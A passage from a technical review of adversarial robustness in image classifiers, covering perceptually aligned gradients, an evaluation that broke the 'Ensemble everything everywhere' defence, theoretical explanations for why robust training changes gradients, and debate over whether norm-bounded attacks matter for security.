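which is a single weighted sum of the pixels. It changes steadily across the whole space, and the boundary between the two classes lies halfway between their representatives. The trained networks cannot be this simple, because such a classifier would be too inaccurate on photographs. But the objective pulls them in its direction, and a score that changes slowly over long distances is hard to alter with a small perturbation.

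The results give some support to this explanation. The one-image proxy worked about as well as the class mean and better than the nearest neighbour, even though the nearest neighbour suits the individual image and an arbitrary photograph of a frog is a poor guide to how a particular picture of a truck should change. The quality of the direction therefore does not seem to explain the differences between these three.

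The diffusion proxy gives much better directions, but it could import robustness from the diffusion model. For an image x_t that contains noise, Ganz and colleagues use the identity

$$\nabla \log p(c\,|\,x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t\,|\,c) - \nabla \log p(x_t)$$

The diffusion model, trained on noisy images, estimates both terms on the right. The left side is the gradient of an ideal classifier for images with that amount of noise. The new classifier is trained only on clean images, but it learns to copy gradients suited to noisy ones, much as if it had been trained with a network like the one Kaur's group used. Ganz's group refused to use gradients from a robust classifier because that would have made the argument circular, but their best proxy may have a milder form of the same problem.

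Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B on ImageNet to make its logit gradients match a map of each photograph's edges. They used the same map for every class, so the target contained no information about classes. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from zero to 35.0%, over 60% of what adversarial training gave, with 76.8% clean accuracy. They take this as evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness. But an edge map does not show how to turn a dog into a cat, so a network can gain considerable robustness without learning class-specific directions.

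A variation on this experiment shows that a network's saliency maps can look like edge drawings without the network being robust. The researchers matched the edges to a saliency map, which ignores whether each derivative is positive or negative, instead of to the gradient itself. On a ResNet-50 with GeLU, the maps matched the edges almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. The network kept only 2.8% accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack, close to the 1.0% of a standard network. The version that kept the signs reached 25.5%, although it matched the edges less closely (0.74). In the saliency-map version, the sign of the gradient flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, which was not visible in the map. The smoothness of the gradient explains the difference in robustness better than resemblance to the photograph does.

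### A defence that failed

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built a defence that does not need adversarial training. It is based on the idea that a network is robust if attacks on it produce changes people can interpret. The network receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise and small shifts. Separate classifiers make predictions from its intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores so that no single layer can dominate. Attacks on the network produced recognizable objects, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

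Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence from its published code and designed attacks for it. The defence's random noise made the loss so uneven that ordinary gradient steps got stuck, and CrossMax obscured useful gradients. To find perturbations, they replaced CrossMax with a simple average and averaged the gradient over up to 100 random draws. They then applied the perturbations to the original defence.

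| Attack, L∞ budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD, with CrossMax replaced | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Best combination of attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from only 100 test images per dataset, but the drop is far too large for sampling error to explain. The researchers also corrected a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation, which had allowed perturbations larger than the limit. Some of the successful perturbations still looked like features of another class. ME-Net, an older defence, had shown the same combination of interpretable gradients and low robustness.

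The defence's gradients probably look good because they pass back through several reduced copies of the image. This makes each gradient a sum of coarse and fine patterns, with more large-scale structure than usual. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that building a perturbation from several resolutions also produced recognizable pictures from ordinary pretrained classifiers and from CLIP, which have no special resistance to attack. In those cases, the structure came from the search method, much as it came from the regularizers in early feature visualization.

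The result does not rule out some robustness to smaller changes. The defence kept about 11% accuracy at 8/255, more than Aggarwal's network with a budget of 1/255, and Zhang's group did not report attacks with smaller budgets. But the result is a clear counterexample to the claim that aligned gradients make a network robust at the level researchers normally test.

### Which implications hold

Noise training with smoothing produces aligned gradients without adversarial training, and so do gradient penalties. Robust networks may not all have them, though. Salvatore and colleagues got unrecognizable images from a CIFAR-10 network with 43.2% robust accuracy, although continuing the search past 90% confidence might have produced clearer ones. But Yin's robust ConvNeXt-L also produced poor images, so the link between robustness and aligned gradients is a strong tendency rather than a rule. *Which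 Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes a narrower condition for aligned gradients, robustness to changes that lead away from natural-looking images.

A model with human-aligned gradients is not necessarily robust. Fort's defence and the edge-drawing ResNet both had readable gradients or maps but little robustness. Training a network for alignment usually makes it more robust, but nobody has shown that the alignment causes the improvement. A useful test would train gradients towards targets that are equally smooth but don't resemble anything. If robustness rose just as much, the improvement would not depend on gradients looking like real objects.

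Adversarial training also protects less against misleading gradients than some researchers assume. Bojan and colleagues (2026) justify using it partly by arguing that a robust classifier's gradients resist arbitrary manipulation, because the attack used in training depends on them. This is plausible for the gradient of the loss, which the attack follows, but it does not hold for logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret's teapot trick changes neither the loss nor the attack, so it also works on an adversarially trained network.

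## Why robust training changes what gradients show

Adversarial training, random noise and gradient penalties can all make a network's gradients easier to recognize, so a good explanation has to cover more than one training method. Researchers have proposed four explanations. Robust training may make a network drop features that people cannot see, or it may act as a penalty on large gradients. It may also teach the network to ignore changes that lead away from natural images, or reduce the overlap between its internal features. These explanations are partly compatible, but they differ on why a standard network's gradient looks like noise.

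### Dropping weak features

Tsipras and colleagues studied the trade-off between robustness and accuracy with an artificial task simple enough to solve by hand. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features, each following a bell curve with mean 0.03y and variance 1, so that each has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time.

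The average of the weak features has the same mean, 0.03y, but a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount against the label. This changes the mean to −0.03y, so the average has the right sign only about 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

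A linear classifier's gradient is simply its list of weights. Scaled to length 1, the weights of a classifier that averages the weak features and of one that uses only the strong feature are

$$w_{\text{average}} = (0,\ 0.01,\ 0.01,\ \dots,\ 0.01), \qquad w_{\text{strong}} = (1,\ 0,\ 0,\ \dots,\ 0)$$

If the features were pixels, the first gradient would be an even haze over 10,000 of them and the second a single bright dot.

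Adversarial training leads to the second classifier. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which penalizes answers that are wrong or only narrowly right, the worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ 1 - y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big]$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. A weak feature with weight w adds 0.03w to the correct answer's score on average, but the attacker can take away 0.06w. Any weight on a weak feature is therefore a net loss, and training sets it to zero. The strong feature adds 0.90w on average and loses only 0.06w, so it keeps its weight. Roughly speaking, a feature is worth using only if its correlation with the label is larger than ε.

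Tsipras and colleagues prove that standard training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy on this task, while adversarial training gives 95% for both. Their proof assumes the weak features are slightly stronger, with a mean of at least 0.04 when there are 10,000 of them.

The contrast between the two gradients is slightly exaggerated, because the most accurate classifier would also use the strong feature. The usual log-odds calculation gives the strong feature a weight of 2.94 and each weak feature a weight of 0.06. The strong feature would stand out in this classifier's gradient, but the weak features' weights add up to 600, so the attack still succeeds.

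The task also shows why high clean accuracy can rule out robustness. Suppose the strong feature is −1 while the weak ones point towards +1. Without an attacker, this happens almost only when the label is +1 and the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of examples with that label. An attacker can produce identical inputs from the 95% of examples with label −1 whose strong feature is right. A classifier that answers +1 to such inputs is right about the rare clean examples but wrong about the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common. If p is the accuracy of the strong feature and δ the clean error rate, then

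$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p at 95% and δ at 1%, this gives the 19% limit on robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. Adversarial training cut the sum of the classifier's absolute weights from 41.1 to 13.7 and put no weight on pixels whose correlation with the label was below a threshold. A classifier trained without attacks, on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels, was even more robust, so removing weak features was enough to produce robustness on this task.

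### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

Photographs do not come with a list of strong and weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, therefore built training sets in which mainly one kind of feature could help a network. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst permitted change:

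$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

In the artificial task, an attack with a budget of 0.06 lowers the correlation of a weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 and the correlation of the strong feature from 0.90 to 0.84.

The researchers built a dataset of robust features using representation inversion. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another image at random, changed it until a robust network gave it nearly the same representation as the training image, and gave it the training image's label. Anything the robust network ignores comes from the random starting image and is unrelated to the label. Ordinary training on this dataset produced a network that was accurate on normal test images and resisted attacks. When the researchers built the dataset with a standard network instead, the network trained on it was accurate but had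 almost no robustness.

They then did the reverse, making non-robust features the only useful ones. They perturbed each image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the labels would look wrong. They chose the new class at random in one version and gave each original class a fixed new label in the other, so that all dogs might become "cat". The table shows how well new networks trained on these datasets classified normal, correctly labelled test images.

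| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The fixed version is the more convincing test, because a network that learned from the visible content would label every dog a cat and get all the test images wrong. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in normal photographs and help classify them.

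This result suggests that a standard network's gradient can look like noise and still contain useful information. It also explains why one attack often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same non-robust features. Across five architectures, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by attacks made on the original ResNet-50.

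### Turning the gradient towards the other class

Ilyas and colleagues use a second artificial task to explain why following a robust gradient turns one class into another. The fact that useful features can be invisible does not explain this on its own. In the task, the examples of the two classes form Gaussian clouds centred on μ and −μ. Both clouds have covariance Σ, which describes how much examples of one class vary in each direction. The best classifier labels an example x by the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ, so its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ.

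Suppose an image has two pixels, with means of 1 and 0.1 and variances of 1 and 0.01. The classes differ ten times as much in the first pixel, but the gradient is (1, 10), ten times larger in the second, because the second pixel hardly varies within a class. The cosine between the gradient and the line joining the two class means is only 0.20.

With an L2 budget, adversarial training replaces the covariance with

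$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ generally gets smaller as the budget grows. If λ is 10, the two variances become 1.19 and 0.137, and the gradient becomes (0.84, 0.73). The cosine rises to 0.82, so following the gradient now does much more to make an example resemble the other class. The general theorem is weaker than this example, because it compares standard and robust classifiers only for the least favourable μ.

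Random noise affects the two artificial tasks differently. In the task with one strong feature, adding noise of variance 1 to every feature lowers the accuracy of the average of the weak features only from 99.9% to 98.3%, but that of the strong feature from 95% to 81%. Training on noise would therefore not make a network stop using the weak features. In the Gaussian task, noise adds the same amount to every variance, much as adversarial training does. Noise of variance 0.1 raises the cosine in the two-pixel example from 0.20 to 0.77. The Gaussian task fits the experiments with randomized smoothing better, since those networks had readable gradients without adversarial training.

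### Replies to the feature explanation

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected several replies in the online journal *Distill*. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) challenged the idea that adversarial examples always exploit useful features. He designed perturbations that fool one CIFAR-10 network but not others, by pushing the target network towards a chosen wrong class while keeping ten other networks' answers correct.

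He then repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each image the label of the next class in the list. If a new network learns from the perturbations, it should do well on test images with their true labels. If it learns from the visible content, it should do well when the test labels are also shifted by one class.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | New training, true labels | New training, moved labels |
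|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network almost every time, but new networks trained on them learned nothing useful. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit peculiarities of a single network, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs". Even with the PGD examples, the new network learned from both the perturbations and the visible content, and with the L∞ budget it learned more from the visible content.

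Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that perturbations that do not transfer between networks contain nothing for a new network to learn, as their explanation of transfer predicts. This defends their main claim well, but it does not show how much of a standard network's gradient consists of useful features and how much of quirks of the network.

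Nakkiran's second example has no fragile features in the data. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Overfitting can therefore cause the same vulnerability as weak features.

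In another reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that robust features could account for a small part of the test accuracy in the version of the experiment with random new labels, because the perturbations slightly shift robust features too. This cannot explain the accuracy in the version with fixed new labels, where the robust features point to the wrong class. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) showed that combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one gives a feature that Ilyas and colleagues' definition counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but argue that networks could not have learned to classify normal photographs from such combinations. They also concede, in *Discussion and Author Responses*, that a network need not learn every useful non-robust feature in its data.

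The loss of fragile features also doesn't explain one result about gradients. In Shah's BlockMNIST experiment, the standard networks' gradients highlighted irrelevant lines that had almost no effect on predictions. The networks weren't relying on a fragile feature there, so robust training must have removed something else from the gradient.

### A penalty on the gradient

One candidate is a penalty on the gradient's size, which adversarial training applies without stating it. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

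$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)$$

The attacker wants the permitted δ that makes the last term largest. The dual norm of a gradient g is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can achieve:

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\, \delta\cdot g$$

A perturbation of size ε can achieve ε times as much, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

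Under an L∞ budget, the best attack is the FGSM step. It raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, so the dual norm is L1. Under an L2 budget, the best attack points along the gradient, and the dual norm is also L2.

The choice of budget determines which gradients are penalized most. A gradient of 0.1 at each of 100 pixels and a gradient of 1 at a single pixel both have an L2 norm of 1, so an L2 budget penalizes them equally. Their L1 norms are 10 and 1, so an L∞ budget penalizes the spread-out gradient ten times as much. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, this L∞ penalty is exactly the term ε‖w‖₁ in the hinge loss, and it causes feature selection. The penalty is 0.06 × 100 = 6 for the averaging classifier and 0.06 for the classifier that uses only the strong feature.

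For deep networks, the formula is reliable only when ε is small, because the loss is curved within the norm ball. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network with a penalty of this kind, and its gradients were nearly the same as those of an adversarially trained network, so the first-order effect probably accounts for much of the change.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* tries to turn this reasoning into a theorem for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. It considers networks that minimize the sum of the ordinary loss, ε times a measure of how much an attack of size ε can change the output, and a penalty on large weights. The number of training examples n and the number of hidden units both grow without limit, while ε and the strength λ of the weight penalty shrink to zero in a fixed proportion α. One permitted choice is n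 hidden units with ε and λ both equal to n to the power −1/3. With an L∞ budget, some sequence of the trained networks then approaches a function that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such functions, minimizes

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\mu(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

Here μ is the density of the data, and the last term measures the complexity of f. When several functions classify equally well, training produces a simple one with a gradient that has a small L1 norm and therefore tends to be sparse.

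The theorem has limited relevance to ordinary practice. It assumes that training finds the best possible network and that the data have positive density everywhere in the input region, whereas natural photographs fill only a tiny part of pixel space. The objective matches standard adversarial training only for particular losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, satisfies the theorem's conditions, but it is strictly convex, so there is at most one optimal function. The penalty therefore cannot affect which function is selected in the limit, although it can still affect networks trained with a budget that does not shrink to zero.

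The paper's experiments on real image networks are more informative. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds per budget, larger L∞ budgets lowered the gradient's L1 norm and increased the share of gradient values close to zero. Shrinking the whole gradient would produce both changes, but Hoyer sparsity, which compares the L1 and L2 norms and does not change when the gradient is rescaled, also rose. Salman's ImageNet ResNet-50s showed the same trend. Even budgets small enough to leave clean accuracy almost unchanged made the gradients sparser.

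As the dual-norm argument predicts, neither L2 adversarial training nor stronger weight decay raised Hoyer sparsity. This is good evidence that sparsity comes from the L∞ budget. But the networks that Engstrom's and Santurkar's groups inverted and used to generate images were trained with L2 budgets. Following these networks' gradients can turn an image of one class into another even though the gradients are not especially sparse, so sparsity is a separate effect that cannot explain why gradients become recognizable.

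### Ignoring changes that lead away from natural images

A penalty on the gradient's size does not specify its direction. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), proposes that natural images determine the direction. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and researchers often picture natural images as a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. A small change to a photograph can stay on the surface, giving another natural-looking image, or lead away from it.

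A network has off-manifold robustness if random noise that leads away from the surface changes its output much less than random noise in general. For very small noise, the paper shows that this is the same as having a gradient that lies mostly along the surface:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\to\; \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

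The noise is u, and "off" marks the component pointing away from the surface. If the gradient's component away from the surface has length 3 and its component along the surface has length 4, both ratios are 9/25, or 0.36. The result follows from treating the network as linear near x, so it only restates the question in a form researchers can measure. They still have to explain why robust training would lower the ratio.

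The researchers begin with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which they could build if they knew the exact distribution of images in each class. Its gradient for class c is ∇log p(x | c) − ∇log p(x), the difference that Ganz and colleagues estimated with a diffusion model.

Suppose each image consists of an object that depends on the class and a background that is independent of both. The background contributes equally to both terms of the ideal gradient and cancels, so the gradient highlights only the parts of the image that carry information about the class, which the researchers call the signal. They propose that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they point in directions in which the signal can vary.

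Their argument that robust networks resemble this ideal is informal. A gradient penalty splits into two parts:

$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

The network must respond to changes along the surface to classify well, so reducing the first part of the penalty tends to raise the ordinary loss. All the training images lie on the surface, so training can remove the second part, the off-manifold gradient, with little effect on that loss. The same reasoning may explain BlockMNIST, since a gradient on the irrelevant lines adds to the penalty without helping the network tell the digits apart.

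To test this, the researchers trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and L2 adversarial training, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They then measured how much random changes along the surface and away from it altered each network's output.

They also measured how closely each gradient resembled the score of a diffusion model. The score is the direction that makes a noisy image more probable, and one can compute it from the diffusion model's denoised version of the image:

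$$\nabla_x\log p(x,\sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the amount of noise and D(x, σ) is the denoised image. The researchers compared the two directions with LPIPS, the automatic measure of visual similarity.

All three training methods produced the same sequence of changes as training got stronger. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to changes along the surface. Stronger training reduced the off-manifold sensitivity but left sensitivity along the surface about constant, and the gradients became more like the diffusion scores. Beyond a certain point, the networks also became insensitive to changes along the surface. Their accuracy then fell steeply, and their gradients became less like the scores.

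Too much robustness harms alignment because the differences between real objects are also changes along the surface. A network that must ignore changes large enough to turn one object into another can no longer use the features that separate them. The researchers also saw this decline on a 64-pixel version of ImageNet, but similarity to the scores kept rising across the full-size ImageNet networks they tested. Gaziv's experiment with human observers fits the decline, since image changes made with a budget of 3 altered people's answers more than those made with a budget of 1 or 10.

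This account covers more of the evidence than the others because it predicts similar gradients from three training methods and explains why an intermediate strength works best. However, the measurements test it only indirectly. The autoencoder estimates the surface of whole images, while the claim about perception concerns only the signal. The diffusion score also includes the background, which the ideal classifier's gradient should leave out. LPIPS separated robust from standard networks in Nanda's study but ranked robust networks poorly against each other, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

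The researchers separately tested the role of the signal by adding an irrelevant letter "A" to handwritten digits. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. The experiment supports the account, but in most photographs nobody knows which pixels are irrelevant. Even the background is part of the signal when it helps to identify the object, as it often does.

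The argument from the Bayes-optimal classifier has a gap, which the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues illustrates. The most accurate classifier for that task uses all 10,001 features, so all of them are signal and its gradient lies along the signal, as the argument requires. But almost all of that gradient, measured by the L1 norm, is haze spread over the 10,000 weakly predictive features, and a small attack defeats the classifier. A gradient that lies along the signal is therefore recognizable only if the signal consists of things people can see. The argument needs this further assumption for photographs, and the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the assumption is partly false.

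### Features that share directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. A layer with 20 units has only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent 100 features if it lets their directions overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, works when only a few features are active at a time. If feature i is active with strength a, it also slightly activates every feature j whose direction overlaps with its own:

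$$\text{interference on } j \;=\; a_i\,\langle f_i, f_j\rangle$$

where f is a feature's direction and the angle brackets measure the overlap.

A network can learn a threshold that removes small amounts of interference. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the threshold removes any total below 0.3. Activating one of the 50 by 0.2 adds only 0.02 to the target, which is removed. An attacker who activates all 50 by 0.2 adds 1.0, which passes the threshold. The perturbation would look like noise because the 50 features may have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

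Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making features active less often encourages superposition, so they trained 30 networks that differed in how often features were active. They then attacked each network with input changes of up to 10% of the average input size. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dropped temporarily when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one pair of networks the standard one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

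Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image network, because the true list of features is unknown. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. They expected less superposition to make this easier. As they expected, on Salman's ImageNet ResNet-18s, the same number of directions reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust networks. In another test, PGD attacks raised the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

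Better reconstruction is weak evidence for this explanation because feature selection could also improve reconstruction. Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than reduced superposition, but a network that has dropped thousands of weak features has less to represent, so its activations would be easier to reconstruct. Superposition might then fall as a result of robustness, without having caused the original vulnerability. Their experiments on small networks do support causation in both directions, but those networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify images.

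Superposition also cannot be necessary for adversarial examples. The linear classifier that averages 10,000 weak features has no hidden layer in which features could overlap, yet adversarial attacks still work on it. Reduced superposition is a more promising explanation for the clear images that Engstrom's group got by maximizing single features of robust networks, since a unit that represents one feature should be easier to visualize than one that mixes several. Extending this explanation to input gradients requires assuming that interference between features adds unrelated patterns to the gradient, which Gorton and Lewis did not test.

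### Where the explanations agree and how to separate them

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. The dual-norm formula gives the quantity that adversarial training penalizes, while feature selection and off-manifold robustness describe which parts of the gradient the penalty removes. The last two explanations nearly coincide in the Gaussian task, because a direction with almost no variance within or between the classes leads away from the data, and a classifier that divides by the variance greatly exaggerates any small difference along it. A network might store many such weak features in superposition.

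The off-manifold and feature-selection accounts make different predictions about a weak feature that varies naturally. Suppose researchers gave every photograph a slight overall tint whose shade predicted its class. Images with different tints still look natural, so the off-manifold account predicts that moderate robust training would leave the network's sensitivity to the tint mostly intact. The feature-selection account predicts that the network would stop using the tint once the perturbation budget was large enough to reverse it, even if the change looked natural.

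Researchers could also penalize the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient separately, using an autoencoder to estimate the manifold, or surface, of natural images. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju measured both sensitivities but did not control them independently. If their account is right, penalizing only the off-manifold part should make gradients recognizable with little loss of accuracy, and an equally strong penalty on the on-manifold part should not. If the gradient's overall size matters instead, the two penalties should have similar effects.

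If superposition makes gradients noisy, much wider networks should have cleaner gradients on the same data and task, because their features need not share directions. Shah's proof that feature leakage can occur in an infinitely wide network counts against this explanation, since such a network has no shortage of directions. But the proof covers only a simplified task, so training ordinary image networks of very different widths would still be a useful test.

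## Security research or representation learning

None of the explanations for recognizable gradients depends on anyone attacking the network, so a researcher can value adversarial training for the features it produces, whether or not it works as a defence. Within two years, some of the people who had developed it as a defence were promoting it for its features.

In their NeurIPS 2018 tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter still put security first among the reasons to worry about brittle networks. Their examples included glasses that fool face recognition and voice commands that people cannot understand. But in the last of the tutorial's three parts, "Adversarial Robustness Beyond Security", they asked how a network trained on the min-max objective differs from an ordinary one.

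Most of the differences they listed were drawbacks. Robust networks are harder to train, need to be larger, may be less accurate on clean images and may need more data. In one artificial task, a single training example is enough to learn a classifier with more than 99% accuracy, but the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier that even beats guessing grows with the number of dimensions. They listed readable gradients and plausible changes from one class to another last, under the heading "(Unexpected?) Benefits".

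By 2019 the benefits of robustness had become the main subject. Engstrom and colleagues recommended robustness as "a goal beyond the standard security and reliability context". *Robustness Beyond Security*, a blog post about the same paper, says more cautiously that robustness might be useful for more than protection against adversarial examples. In *Are All Features Created Equal?*, a set of slides from about the same time, Mądry called robustness a "framework for feature engineering" and compared the adversary to a human critic. In this view, the norm ball describes changes that people want a network to ignore, rather than what an attacker can do, and researchers can choose those changes to suit the task.

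Mądry had not given up on security, since the same slides say that researchers were "(finally) starting to succeed" at robust generalization. But security and representation learning have different standards of success. A defence fails on an image if any permitted attack works, while a way of choosing features can be useful even if many attacks still work.

### Whether attackers stay inside the norm ball

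Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the main criticism of norm-bounded work as security research in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Their co-author Goodfellow had helped to start that work. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that used the same rules, in which an attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it by at most ε. Most of these papers claimed to improve security, but Gilmer and colleagues argued that the papers had mostly studied "toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

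To support this, they looked for real situations and sorted them by what the attacker could submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A copy nobody can distinguish from the original | none found |
| Any altered version that keeps the content | a pirated boxing match that must get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not arouse suspicion | a disguise worn past cameras and guards by someone banned from a site |
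| Anything that carries a required message or function | spam, malware |
| Anything at all | an image used to unlock a stolen phone |

People who watch a pirated match will put up with cropping or a thick border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes invisible. A spammer can make an image from scratch, so has no original to stay close to. Even if an attack had to be invisible, an Lp norm would be a poor test of invisibility, since shifting a photograph by one pixel usually counts as a large change.

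Road signs were the most common example in the papers that Gilmer's group criticized. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind.

Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this attack easier. At the clean error rates of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry's group trained, an attacker submitting random photographs would need about 8 attempts on average to find an error in the robust network, and about 21 in the ordinary one. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that more robustness "has no clear relationship to security" unless researchers know what limits an attacker.

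Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about the test set attack, arguing in the same paper that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can exploit them. FGSM finds an error for almost any image in one step, and the same altered image often fools other networks. Developers should therefore weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to how often they expect an attack. In the paper's example plot, one defence is worth using only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

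The same calculation works for any pair of networks. Suppose a share p of the inputs comes from attackers who stay within the budget. Let Δc be the clean accuracy that the robust network gives up and Δr the robust accuracy that it gains. The robust network makes fewer errors overall if

$$p\,\Delta_r > (1-p)\,\Delta_c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{\Delta_c}{\Delta_c+\Delta_r}$$

The next table applies this to the two ResNet-50s of Engstrom and colleagues and to the most robust models that Bunzel lists. The last two rows compare those models with the most accurate ordinary models of any architecture, assuming the ordinary models would get every attacked image wrong.

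| Robust network | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Attacked share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Restricted ImageNet | 5.6 points | 77.2 points | 7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18.2 points | 35.0 points | 34% |
| Best CIFAR-10 model | 5.9 points | 75.3 points | 7% |
| Best ImageNet model | 12.2 points | 62.1 points | 16% |

Few image classifiers receive a third of their inputs from attackers, although a filter for banned images might. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error caused by an attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the share of attacks needed to justify adversarial training for the ImageNet ResNet-50 drops from 34% to about 5%. Adversarial training can therefore make sense for a system that faces rare but damaging attacks. But the calculation assumes that attackers stay inside the norm ball, an assumption Gilmer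 and colleagues reject.

### Reasons to study small perturbations anyway

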